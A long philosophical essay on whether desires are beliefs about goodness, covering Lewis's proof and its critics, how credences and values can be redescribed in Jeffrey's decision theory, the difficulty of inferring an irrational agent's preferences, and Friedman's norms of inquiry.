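Lewis was a causal decision theorist himself, but he thought the causal measure showed which acts to choose and Jeffrey's showed what is desirable. The two conflict in Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box that contains a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if he expected you to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theorists say you should take both, because your choice can't affect what is in the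 closed box. But Williams points out that if you woke up the next day and had forgotten your choice, you would hope you had taken only the closed box. Byrne and Hájek object to separating what is desirable from what one should choose, and suggest that causal decision theorists should use the causal measure for both. Williams finds this objection somewhat persuasive, since it seems odd that you could want something, all things considered, and be able to bring it about, yet be rational in doing the opposite.

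Williams argues that the problem comes back. Where Lewis has the agent learn *A*, Williams has her adopt the credences she has on the counterfactual supposition of *A*. Supposing *A* a second time changes nothing, so the causal value of *A* stays the same, and a version of the independence condition follows. If the agent also knows the relevant chances and weighs outcomes by them, this condition fails in the same way as before.

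Suppose the hiker knows that the spring water makes half of those who drink it ill, purely at random. The causal value of her friend's having drunk, weighted by these chances, is 1/2. Suppose her credence that it would be good if he drank is also 1/2, and is independent of whether he did. If she learns that either he drank or it would be good if he did, or both, this credence rises to 2/3, but the chance that things went well if he drank is still 1/2. So the causal measure doesn't help when part of the outcome is left to chance. It helped in the original example only because the outcome depended on a fact about the spring that his drinking didn't affect.

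The one exception involves causal decision theorists who calculate the value of *A* from credences in counterfactuals, such as "if he had drunk, he would have been fine". For them, the equation is consistent if *A*° is itself a counterfactual of this kind. Williams objects that following this version of causal decision theory leads to terrible choices. In his example, the devil offers you two sweets if you play a game and one if you don't. The game is a long series of coin flips, and you go to hell if they all land heads. On some theories of counterfactuals, it is simply true that if you flipped a fair coin a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time. Someone following this version would then give no weight to hell and play the game. The objection depends on which theory of counterfactuals is right, but Williams expects similar problems whenever credences in counterfactuals differ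 from known chances.

Byrne and Hájek mention two other ways to resist the proof. It may apply only to extremely idealised agents, or decision theory may be unable to express what Hume's opponents believe.

### Whether "good" keeps the same meaning

Lewis's proof assumes that *A*° is the same proposition throughout. Hájek and Pettit suggest that it may not be, because "*A* is good" may be like "I am thirsty", which expresses different propositions when different people say it. If what the hiker means by "it would be good if he drank" depends on her state of mind, the ranger's answer might change what she means as well as how confident she is. Her credence in the new proposition might then be 1/2, matching the desirability.

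Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it was too easy. If a defender can choose a new *A*° for every state of mind, she only needs to find some proposition whose credence happens to match the desirability of *A*, and there will nearly always be one. Lewis saw no reason to regard such a proposition as the claim that *A* is objectively good.

Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories in ethics give a principled reason for *A*° to vary. According to the theory G. E. Moore called subjectivism, calling something good means that one approves of it. On James Dreier's theory, it means that the thing meets the relevant standards, which may be the speaker's own. A theory of right action can also make what is right for someone depend on that person's credences, for example by holding that the right act is the one with the best expected results given those credences.

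Such theories face a familiar problem in explaining disagreement. If the hiker says it would be good to rebuild the hut and another member of her club denies it, then on these theories each is reporting their own attitude, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people may assume their minds work alike. A difference in attitude would then be a sign that someone has gone wrong, so they would still have something to discuss.

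Their reply blocks the proof, but subjectivism fits poorly with the view that desires are beliefs. If believing that water is good means believing that one approves of it, then the belief is about an attitude the person already has. The hiker's belief that she approves of reaching water could be false, and her approval looks much more like a desire than her belief about it. The theories of right action are better in this respect, because they can make rightness depend on her credences about outcomes rather than on what she wants.

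### Whether Lewis stated the view correctly

Campbell counts Ruth Weintraub and Steven Daskal among the critics who think the equation was never a plausible statement of what Hume's opponents believe. If so, those opponents could reject it without giving up their view. Weintraub has also pointed out that the thesis is interesting only as a claim about rational people, because it is obvious that ordinary people often fail to want what they believe to be good. Bradley and Stefánsson take up this point in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) and conclude that many Humeans could accept the thesis. Michael Smith, for example, allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs, although he thinks the two are distinct states.

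If so, the proof applies to more than Lewis intended. Bradley and Stefánsson note that *A*° could mean that *A* would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. Even someone who thinks value depends entirely on desire might expect a rational person to want things in proportion to her confidence that they will satisfy her. Lewis's proof, if it works, rules this out too. Williams also thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the equation as a straw man. A consistent equation would let philosophers use the mathematics of decision theory to study the link between motivation and belief about value, so it matters to both sides if the most obvious candidate fails.

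### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, question whether a rational person's beliefs must ever break the independence condition. They describe each possible world as a pair, consisting of all the facts apart from value and all the truths about value. They then suppose that the agent treats the two as independent, so that

P(world) = P(its facts) × P(its values)

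On this model, learning a purely factual proposition never changes a belief purely about value. If *A* is purely factual and *A*° is purely about value, the desire-as-belief thesis, the invariance assumption and the independence condition all hold, however many facts the agent learns. Only mixed information, such as "*A* is true or *A* is good", can break the independence. Williams also thinks this is the natural place to resist the proof. Bayesians hold that people should conditionalise on what they learn, but this doesn't imply that a person could rationally learn every proposition without also changing her view of what is good.

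However, most ordinary desires depend on both facts and values. The hiker thinks it would be good if her friend drank because she thinks that relieving his thirst is good and that the water may be clean. Whether the spring is clean is a matter of fact, and there is nothing odd about learning from a ranger that either he drank or the spring is clean. Bradley and List accept that their separation won't always be possible. They say in a footnote that the least objectionable version of the thesis concerns only propositions that specify all the facts apart from value, which excludes nearly everything people want.

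Bradley and List would give up the invariance assumption where *A* and *A*° are correlated. They see no reason why learning that something has happened should leave the desire for it unchanged if whether it happens is evidence about whether it is good. In their view, three claims conflict: desire always matches belief in goodness, learning that something is true never changes the desire for it, and what is true is sometimes correlated with what is good. Humeans can give up the first claim, and defenders of the thesis can give up either of the others.

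### Whether learning that something is true changes its desirability

The invariance assumption has had several well-known supporters, as Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, but Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it conflicts with Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey usually interpreted desirability as news value, or how welcome it would be to learn that something is true. A tautology, such as "either he is safe or he isn't", is never news, so he gave it a desirability of zero at all times.

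Suppose the friend's safe return is worth 10 to the hiker on some fixed scale, and his failure to return is worth 0. If she thinks the two outcomes equally likely, her expected value is 5. The news that he is safe would then be worth 5, and the news that he isn't, −5. If she becomes 90 per cent confident that he is safe, her expected value rises to 9, so good news would be worth only 1 and bad news −9. Once she is certain that he is safe, hearing it again is worth nothing. On this interpretation, learning that *A* is true always changes the desirability of *A*, unless she was already indifferent to it.

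Lewis had an argument for invariance that didn't depend on Jeffrey's interpretation. He held that a fully specified possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, and that its value follows from that hypothesis whatever the agent believes. For example, if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to be in terrible pain, that would be good. Lewis thought pain is not in fact good, but said this should only make him give the possibility very little credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument requires propositions that make claims about their own goodness, and that a defender of the thesis needn't accept that such propositions exist. She can hold that it may be good for it to rain tomorrow without holding that it may be good for that to be good.

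Giving up invariance blocks the proof but has an odd consequence for belief. If desire still has to match belief in goodness, then once the hiker is certain that her friend is safe, her confidence that his safety is good must fall to the level of her desire for a tautology. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers have changed, because the zero point has moved. She still ranks the worlds in which he is safe above those in which he isn't. They are right about the ranking, but a belief that weakens in this way seems to be about whether his safety would be better than she expects, which is not what people usually mean by believing that something is good.

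They also offer a counterexample to the simple thesis that doesn't use invariance. You are out sailing when your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. You also think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving only one. If you are 90 per cent confident that saving Ann would be good, then under the thesis saving her has a desirability of 0.9. Saving both should then have a desirability of about 1.8, but no credence can be higher than 1.

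To keep the thesis, one would have to be no more than 50 per cent confident that it would be good to save Ann. With six friends in the water, one could be no more than one-sixth confident that it would be good to save a particular one of them. One could instead deny that saving both friends is much more desirable than saving one. But if one's credence is 0.9 that saving one would be good and 0.95 that saving both would be, saving the second adds only about 5 per cent to the desirability, and most people would take considerable risks to save a second friend. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that moving to causal decision theory doesn't help with this problem.

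The example refutes every version of the thesis on which things are either good or not. It also makes precise an earlier point about Gregory's informal theory, that being confident that one has a reason differs from thinking the reason weighty. A thesis that allows many degrees of goodness avoids the problem, because someone can be certain that rescuing both is good to a higher degree.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend a version of Broome's equation with this feature. If Jeffrey's theory is correct, though, the desirability of *A* changes when the agent learns *A*, while each P(*G*ᵢ | *A*) stays the same. They conclude that which worlds count as good to degree *i* must change with the agent's desirabilities. They agree with Hájek and Pettit that the content of claims about goodness varies, but they think Lewis's original proof was unsound, while Hájek and Pettit accept it.

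### Whether "*A* is good" is a separate proposition

Campbell accepts the invariance assumption and conditionalisation, and argues that Lewis went wrong in treating *A*° as logically independent of *A*. Let *H* be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. A rational person is certain that it would be good for *H* to be true, so on the desire-as-belief thesis V(*H*) is 1 and V(not-*H*) is 0. Applying Jeffrey's formula to a tautology, first with *H* and then with any proposition *A*, gives

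P(*H*) = V(*A*) × P(*A*) + V(not-*A*) × P(not-*A*)

If she now learns *A*, the left side becomes P(*H* | *A*) and the right side becomes V(*A*). Since V(*A*) is also her credence in *A*°, it follows that

P(*A*°) = P(*H* | *A*)

Campbell concludes that a credence that *A* is good is really a conditional credence. Learning that either *A* or *A*° is true would then not make P(*A*°) and P(*A*° | *A*) differ, because both are the same conditional credence. In the ranger example, the hiker's credence that it would be good if her friend drank would stay at 1/2, and we would have been wrong to identify it with her credence that the spring is clean.

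Campbell raises a serious problem for this. In earlier work on conditionals, Lewis had argued that there is no systematic way to find, for any two propositions, a third whose credence always equals the credence in the first given the second. If Lewis is right, no proposition can do what Campbell needs *A*° to do. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave against the thesis, and that philosophers still dispute the earlier results.

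Even so, his defence changes what the thesis claims. An ordinary belief, such as the hiker's belief that the spring is clean, represents the world as being a certain way. If no proposition corresponds to "*A* is good", then her credence that *A* is good doesn't do this. It is only her estimate of how likely a good outcome is if *A* is true, which is close to what Price originally proposed.

### What the proof leaves open

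Lewis's proof counts against one equation, which says that the strength of an agent's desire equals their credence in a single proposition about goodness, whose content stays the same as the agent learns. The proof also assumes Jeffrey's measure of desire or something like it, invariance, and that one can conditionalise on mixed propositions. The case of Ann and Bob doesn't need most of these assumptions, but it applies only if goodness has no degrees.

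Gregory's theory doesn't imply that equation. He holds that the strength of a desire depends on how weighty the person believes her reasons to be, and Broome's equation suggests how he could allow for uncertainty. Suppose the hiker thinks that, if she drinks, her reason to do so is equally likely to have a weight of 10 or 4. The strength of her desire could then be the average, 7, which Lewis's proof doesn't rule out.

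But 7 summarises several of her beliefs about how weighty her reason might be, and is not her credence in anything. Her desire would therefore have to consist in all of those beliefs together, or else be a further state that ought to match them. A Humean can accept the same calculation and hold that the desire is a further state. The equation can't settle whether the Humean is right, because it only relates the strength of a desire to the strengths of some beliefs, and that relation could hold whether or not the desire is distinct from the beliefs.

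## Whether an agent's choices show which of its states are beliefs

Lewis and his critics assumed that a rational person has definite credences and desires, and argued about how they are related. But the hiker's left turn at the fork could be explained by either a wish to reach the spring or a wish to avoid it, given suitable credences. If all her choices taken together are just as ambiguous, we can't tell from them which credences and values are hers. Perhaps we can't tell from anything else about her either, and whoever describes her decides which of her states count as beliefs and which as goals.

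### Two donors

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who used to fund a malaria charity. At the time, both thought that research on making artificial intelligence safe had a 0.001 per cent chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. That made the research worth 100,000 lives in expectation, less than they could save by fighting malaria. April now thinks the research has a 10 per cent chance of working. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001 per cent, but moral arguments about the long-term future have convinced her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now value the research at a billion lives, and both fund it.

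Their donations don't show that April changed her credence in success while Autumn changed how much she values it. (If wanting something is believing it good, Autumn changed a belief too, but hers is about value and not about the research's prospects.)

Other choices might show the difference. April should pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the research works, while Autumn should pay almost nothing. But this test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to each of them whether or not the research works.

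### Prizes that are worth more in some states than in others

The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a 1971 letter to Leonard Savage, whose decision theory derives an agent's credences from her preferences between bets. Aumann imagined a man whose beloved wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man thinks she is as likely to survive as a coin is to land heads, yet he would rather win $100 if she survives than if the coin lands heads, because the money would mean nothing to him if she died. Someone who inferred his credences from his bets would conclude that he thinks she will probably live.

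In general, an observer can multiply all the utilities in a state *s* by a positive number *k*(*s*), and divide the credence in that state by the same number:

Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*) = Σ (P(*s*) / *k*(*s*)) × (*k*(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*))

The expected utility of every act stays the same. If the new credences don't add up to 1, rescaling them all doesn't change the ranking of the acts. For example, the hiker at the fork has a credence of 0.6 that the spring is on the left, and water is worth 1 to her. An observer could say instead that her credence is 0.5, and that everything is worth 1.2 times as much to her if the spring is on the left and 0.8 times as much if it is on the right. Going left is still worth 0.6 and going right 0.4. No bet on the spring could rule out this second description, though it would be odd for her to care more about everything if the spring is on the left.

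Financial traders use this freedom. According to *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, they often model products as if losses were more likely than they are, because this simplifies the mathematics. The inflated probability stands in for the extra harm a loss would do.

One way to avoid the problem is to use a prize whose value doesn't depend on the state. David Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, points out that someone may prefer a dollar if there is no hyperinflation to ten dollars if there is, because ten dollars would then buy very little. He suggests replacing the money with a happy planet appearing far away. If you are indifferent between the planet appearing if there is hyperinflation and it appearing if a random number generator gives a result with a 10 per cent chance, your credence in hyperinflation is 10 per cent. But if the question is how many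 alien civilisations exist, another happy planet may matter less the more civilisations there already are. Whether a prize is worth the same in every state depends on what the person values, so an observer has to know something about her values before using her bets to measure her credences.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that theories like Savage's get a unique set of credences only by making an implausible assumption. They assume that, for any two events, some options are exactly as good for the agent if the first event happens as other options are if the second happens. To compare the husband's credence that his wife will die with his credence that she will live, we would need prizes and penalties that made the two outcomes equally good for him, and there may be none.

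### The exact result for Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's theory needs no such prizes, because the agent only has to rank propositions as she actually takes them to be. The theory also has no layer of outcomes whose value is independent of her beliefs. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends. How much he wants the swim depends on how likely he thinks he is to get cramp, how much he minds cramp depends on how likely he thinks it is to make him drown, and so on.

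Let P(*X*) be the agent's credence in a proposition *X*, and V(*X*) its desirability. Now choose four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and define

P′(*X*) = P(*X*) × (*c*V(*X*) + *d*)

V′(*X*) = (*a*V(*X*) + *b*) / (*c*V(*X*) + *d*)

The new pair ranks all propositions exactly as the old one does, under three conditions:

1. *ad* − *bc* is greater than 0, so that V′ rises whenever V does.
2. *c*V(*X*) + *d* is greater than 0 for every proposition *X* that the agent thinks possible, so that no probability is negative.
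3. *c*V(*T*) + *d* = 1, where *T* is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that P′(*T*) is 1.

Multiplying the two new quantities together shows why it works. P′(*X*) × V′(*X*) equals *a*P(*X*)V(*X*) + *b*P(*X*). When two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities, and the same goes for probability times desirability. The new quantities are combinations of the old ones, so they add up in the same way, which is all that Jeffrey's rule for averaging requires.

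The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the result in the 1960s, and Jeffrey devotes a section of *The Logic of Decision* to it. Broome notes that, under Bolker's axioms, a formula of this kind relates any two utility functions that represent the same preferences.

Suppose the hiker is thinking about tomorrow's weather, which will be sunny, cloudy or stormy. Take *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1/2 and *d* = 1.

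| | Sunny | Cloudy | Stormy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description: credence P | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| First description: desirability V | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second description: credence P′ | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Second description: desirability V′ | 2/3 | 0 | −2 |

On the first description, she thinks sun and a storm are equally likely, and she would dislike a storm as much as she would like sun. On the second, she thinks sun is three times as likely as a storm, but she would dislike a storm three times as much as she would like sun.

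We can check this for the disjunction "it will be sunny or cloudy". Using the first description, its desirability is (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) / (3/4) = 1/3. Using the second, it is (3/8 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0) / (7/8) = 2/7. The formula also gives (1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1) = 2/7. On both descriptions, she would most like to hear "sunny", then "sunny or cloudy", then "cloudy". "Sunny or stormy" has a desirability of 0 on both, so she would be just as pleased to hear it as to hear "cloudy".

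Her preferences reveal some of her credences. The formula leaves her credence in cloudy weather at 1/2, and it never changes the relative likelihood of two propositions she finds equally desirable. Broome explains how to test whether she thinks two such propositions are equally likely. Suppose she doesn't mind whether her friend took the north route or the south route, but would be less pleased if he had stayed at home. If she is indifferent between "north or home" and "south or home", she must think the two routes equally likely. If she thought one route more likely, she would prefer the option that included it, because that option would carry a smaller chance that he stayed at home. The ambiguity affects comparisons between things she wants to different degrees, such as sun and storm.

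### A redescription in which choices become evidence

In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski draws each proposition as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the proposition's probability, and its vertical part is that probability times the proposition's desirability. The arrow for a disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of their arrows, and the agent prefers the proposition whose arrow has the greater slope. Rotating the whole diagram changes both parts of each arrow, but if every arrow still points to the right, the order of their slopes stays the same, and so do the agent's preferences.

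Demski's example shows how strange the new credences can be. A traveller can go left or right in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandit country worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. The traveller should go left. After Demski rotates the diagram by 30 degrees, going left is still best, but it is now evidence about which world the traveller is in. Once the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, Left World still has a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.25 if the traveller goes left.

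A commenter asks how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact that it doesn't influence. Demski agrees that the correlation is weird, but says it follows from Jeffrey's theory. One could rule it out by requiring that the traveller's choice give him no evidence about which world he is in. In this example, only the original credences meet that requirement. The requirement is sensible for anyone who knows how the paths and worlds are connected, but it is an additional claim about the traveller's beliefs that doesn't follow from his preferences.

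### Whether learning or stronger preferences would settle it

The two descriptions still give the hiker the same preferences after she learns something, provided she conditionalises under both. Once she learns *E*, *X* has the desirability that "*X* and *E*" had before, and the ranking of all such propositions was already the same on both descriptions. For example, if she learns that it won't be cloudy, her credences in sun and storm become 1/2 and 1/2 on the first description and 3/4 and 1/4 on the second, but the prospect of tomorrow is worth 0 on both.

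A comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* contains an apparent counterexample. A founder whose company has a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion might find it more comfortable to think that it has a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion. Her expected profit is $0.9 billion in both cases. She then gets evidence that is twice as likely if the company will succeed as if it will fail. Her credence should rise from 10 to about 18 per cent, making the company worth $1.64 billion. But on the comfortable figures, her credence rises from 90 to about 95 per cent, and the company is worth only $0.95 billion. If a buyer offered $1.2 billion both before and after the news, a founder with accurate credences would sell before it and refuse afterwards, whereas one who believed the comfortable figures would sell both times.

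The comfortable figures fail because they leave the value of the offer unchanged, whereas Jeffrey's formula changes all the values. If *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 80/81 and *d* = 1/9, the company's value rises from 0.90 to 0.95 as before, but the offer is now worth about 0.93, so she again sells before the news and refuses after it. If a founder adopts a comforting belief but still values money as usual, she will make worse decisions, and an observer could notice this. The observer won't find any such mistake by redescribing everything she values.

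If an agent's values are unbounded in both directions, its choices do determine its credences. A positive *c* would make *c*V(*X*) + *d* negative for some sufficiently bad *X*, and a negative *c* would make it negative for some sufficiently good *X*. So *c* has to be 0, *d* has to be 1, and the credences can't change. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* states the general condition geometrically: an agent's credences are unique if every mixture of probability and probability times desirability, except a rescaling of the credences, is negative somewhere.

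Joyce thinks that nobody should have unbounded values, partly because of the St Petersburg paradox. In one version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the utility of the prize starts at 2 and doubles with each further toss. The expected utility is infinite, so the gamble is worth more than any prize it offers. If Joyce is right, ambiguity is normal for a rational agent.

Joyce concludes that we should not derive beliefs from preferences. Otherwise we would have to say that the hiker has no view about whether sun is more likely than a storm, and that she could acquire one just by caring more about the weather. He also points out that a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely and treat one thing as evidence for another. He wants the theory to start from two rankings, one of what the agent prefers and one of what she is more confident in.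 *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives conditions under which two such rankings determine a unique probability function.

*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* derives a unique probability function from preferences alone by having the agent also rank conditionals, such as "if it isn't cloudy, it will be sunny". According to the theorem, the probability of a conditional equals the probability of its second part given its first. If Lewis was right that no ordinary proposition always has this probability, then the conditionals the agent ranks are not ordinary propositions. The comments on *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* instead suggest accepting the ambiguity as a form of imprecise probability. But the hiker may be quite sure that sun and storm are equally likely, even though her preferences don't show it.

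### When the agent may be irrational

So far, we have assumed that the agent is rational, and every redescription has kept her preferences in the same order. If she prefers sun to storms on one description, she prefers it on all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without the assumption of rationality, even the order of her preferences is uncertain.

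Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner covers all her reasoning, including her biases and false beliefs. Even an observer who knows her policy perfectly, and can therefore predict everything she will do, can't tell what she wants, because for any reward function there is some planner that would turn it into that policy. They prove this with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces her policy.

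For example, all of these fit everything the thirsty hiker does:

- She wants water and pursues it fairly sensibly.
- She wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- At each moment, she wants only to do exactly what she is doing.
- She wants to avoid water, and plans as badly for that as the first hiker plans well for getting it.

Asking her wouldn't help, since her answers are part of the policy too.

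Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second, third or fourth. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them both. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, and a programmer could build the second or third from the policy with a few lines of code, so both are among the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so the fourth explanation, in which the hiker wants to avoid water, is about as simple as the one in which the hiker wants it.

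These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a function are short. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, partly because it would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. The conjecture may be wrong, but the problem of the fourth explanation doesn't depend on it.

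Still, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. The result leaves open that the hiker really wants water and that we know she does, but we don't know it from her behaviour alone.

### Why preferences divide into beliefs and values

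In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai, who writes about the foundations of decision theory, asks why human preferences divide into beliefs and values. He suggests that the division might be an accident of human evolution rather than a feature of all rational minds, though he doesn't claim that this is likely.

Part of the question is why preferences have the structure that expected utility requires. For example, if you prefer getting an apple to getting an orange when a coin lands heads, that preference shouldn't depend on what you would get if it landed tails. Dai thinks people's preferences roughly meet this requirement and finds that puzzling, but one commenter replies that they don't meet it.

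The other part is why we describe this structure with one probability function and one utility function. Dai and Demski both cite Vladimir Nesov's 2009 observation that two probability functions would also work. Adding 2 to each desirability in the first description of the hiker makes them all positive without changing her preferences. Multiplying each by its probability and dividing by the total then gives a second probability function Q, which assigns 3/8 to sun, 1/2 to cloud and 1/8 to storm. She prefers one proposition to another when its ratio Q(*X*) / P(*X*) is higher. Q's values are also her credences in the second description, so the same function helps represent what she wants in the first description and represents what she believes in the second.

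Dai thinks this matters because people regard beliefs as more objective than values. He mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an artificial intelligence would work out what humanity would want if, among other things, people's false beliefs were corrected. The AI would treat people's values with much more respect than their beliefs.

Suppose someone wants to help the hiker in this way, and the true chances of sun, cloud and storm are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. On the first description, she already has the right credences, so she remains indifferent between "cloudy" and "sunny or stormy". On the second, the helper has to correct her credences without changing her values. The desirability of "sunny or stormy" then falls from 0 to (2/3 − 2) / 2 = −2/3, so she comes to prefer "cloudy". Although both descriptions fit all her original preferences, they have different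 implications for what she would want if she were better informed.

One commenter replies that keeping beliefs and values separate takes less computation. An agent that stored two probability functions would have to conditionalise both whenever it learned something, whereas an agent with one probability function and a utility for each fully specified outcome has to update only the probability function. This is a good reason not to use Nesov's representation, but it doesn't favour either description of the hiker, since each has one set of credences to update and one set of values to keep.

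The same commenter has a better answer to that question. Agents who start with the same prior (the credences they have before any evidence) can share what they learn just by reporting their current credences. On the second description, the hiker's 1/8 for a storm partly reflects how much she dislikes storms, and a friend who minded them less would have to know that before he could use her forecast. Agents may therefore have had an evolutionary advantage if they had similar priors and differed, as far as possible, only in their values. This would explain why creatures who talk to each other distinguish beliefs from values as they do, though the explanation applies less to an agent that never communicates.

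A comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* adds that people can improve their decisions most easily by keeping their credences close to the frequencies of events. If a quarter of days like tomorrow are stormy, the hiker can check a credence of 1/4 against the record, but she has no similar way to check 1/8. This gives her a reason to keep her credences separate from her values. An observer still can't assume that she has succeeded, because she may have credences that don't match the frequencies.

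### Priors as degrees of caring

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai supposes that all possible worlds are real and suggests that the probabilities in a prior might measure how much someone cares about what happens in each. The idea attracts him because priors seem arbitrary, and arbitrariness seems less troubling in what people care about than in what they believe. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular prior favours some worlds over others. One popular prior gives more weight to worlds that a short computer program could generate, but which programs are short depends on the choice of computer.

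One commenter objects that people could then choose a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything goes well for them. Dai replies that people can't choose what they care about like this, and asks whether you would spend all your money on lottery tickets if someone gave you a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, you already care about the worlds in which you would lose, and perhaps you care more about simple worlds. The commenter also remembers that wishing never worked, and takes this as evidence about which kind of world he is in.

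On Dai's proposal, the hiker should still conditionalise when she sees hoofprints, because they show which worlds her choice can affect. Only her prior, the starting point before any evidence, becomes a matter of how much she cares about different worlds. This is less strange than it sounds, because a belief is supposed to change with the evidence, and nobody can have got such a prior from evidence. But credences also seem to involve expecting something, and caring about a world is different from expecting to find oneself in it. Matolcsi, who is sympathetic to thinking of probabilities as bets, explains surprise as a lost bet, because the surprised person spent her time planning for something else. This doesn't explain why someone who has insured her house and practised escaping from it can still be astonished when it catches fire.

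### Looking inside the agent

The argument about ambiguity concerns only what an agent prefers or does, but its internal workings can also be evidence of its beliefs. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah shows that one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility by giving a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to anything else. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function. Shah imagines finding, inside an agent like this, a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no influence on its actions. We would then have reason to think the agent has something like beliefs, although its behaviour gave no sign of them.

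Simplicity may also be a better guide here. Shah argues that an explicit utility function must be relatively simple to fit inside an agent, and that simple utility functions usually lead to behaviour we would recognise as pursuing a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't contradict this, because it is about the simplest explanation of a policy, not about what the agent physically stores (a twitching robot, for example, stores no list of rewards for twitching).

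Some agents may store nothing that is clearly a belief or a value. In the comments on Dai's question, two people disagree about a dog that barks, gets hurt and barks less afterwards. One holds that the dog's values are the same as before and that it has learned that barking leads to pain. The other suggests that the injury has simply weakened the connections in the dog's brain that lead to barking, and that it would be arbitrary to call this a change in either belief or value. (The evidence about whether human brains keep the two apart is also limited, as the dispute over active inference showed.)

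An experimenter could try to find out by giving the dog a drug that stops it minding pain. If the dog expects barking to hurt and dislikes pain, it should start barking again straight away, without any new experience of barking. If the connections have only weakened, the drug should make no immediate difference. Immediate barking would be good evidence for a separate state that represents what barking leads to. The experimenter would still be relying on an assumption about the dog's values, that the drug changed how much it minds pain and not what it expects.

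## Whether beliefs gathered for a purpose can be knowledge

A person can ask whether her own beliefs amount to knowledge, even if an observer can't work out exactly what she believes from her choices. To know something, she must be right about it and believe it on good grounds, so that she isn't right just by luck. Goals could interfere with having good grounds, because someone who investigates a question in order to get something may be tempted to accept the answer she wants.

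### Where a goal can affect a search

A goal can affect which question a person asks, which evidence she gathers, and what she concludes from it. Suppose the hiker's club sends her to find out whether the ground beside the ruined hut will support a new one. The club's plan explains why she asks about the ground and not the moss growing on it, and why she digs test pits. But if every pit is full of wet clay, her wish for a hut is not evidence that the ground will support one.

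She can know that the ground is too soft, even though she would never have looked if the club had not wanted to build. If the pits had shown solid rock, she could have known that the ground was sound, even though that result would have delighted her. She would lack knowledge if she had been set on concluding that the ground was sound whatever she dug up. In this example, a goal can set the question and guide the search without preventing knowledge, as long as the conclusion depends only on the evidence.

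### Counting windows

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that it is hard to keep goals separate from the standards for belief. She imagines standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. During that hour she could learn a great deal about the people going past, or work out things from what she already knows, such as the time in Shanghai. But then she would lose count, so she has to ignore nearly all of it.

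Two norms, or standards for what people ought to do or may do, seem to apply to her:

- The means norm: if you want to find the answer to a question, you ought to take whatever steps are necessary to find it.
- The evidence norm: if you have excellent evidence for something, you may form the belief that it is true.

Friedman calls the means norm the Zetetic Instrumental Principle, from a Greek verb for seeking. Once the person counting has to concentrate to succeed, the principle forbids her to form beliefs about the passers-by, because she can't do that and count at the same time. The evidence norm permits her to form them. If, as some philosophers think, people are *required* to believe what their evidence supports, she will break one of the two norms whatever she does.

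Friedman thinks the means norm is also an epistemic norm, one that concerns knowledge and good belief, because people follow it to get from ignorance to knowledge. If it were only practical advice, like being told to leave now to catch a train, the conflict would be unremarkable. She thinks epistemologists are too narrow when they say what people should do with information that happens to reach them, but not how people should get the information they need. She concludes that epistemic norms and norms of inquiry are the same, and she is inclined to give up the evidence norm as a general permission. People would still be allowed to believe what their evidence supports when this serves their inquiries in the right way.

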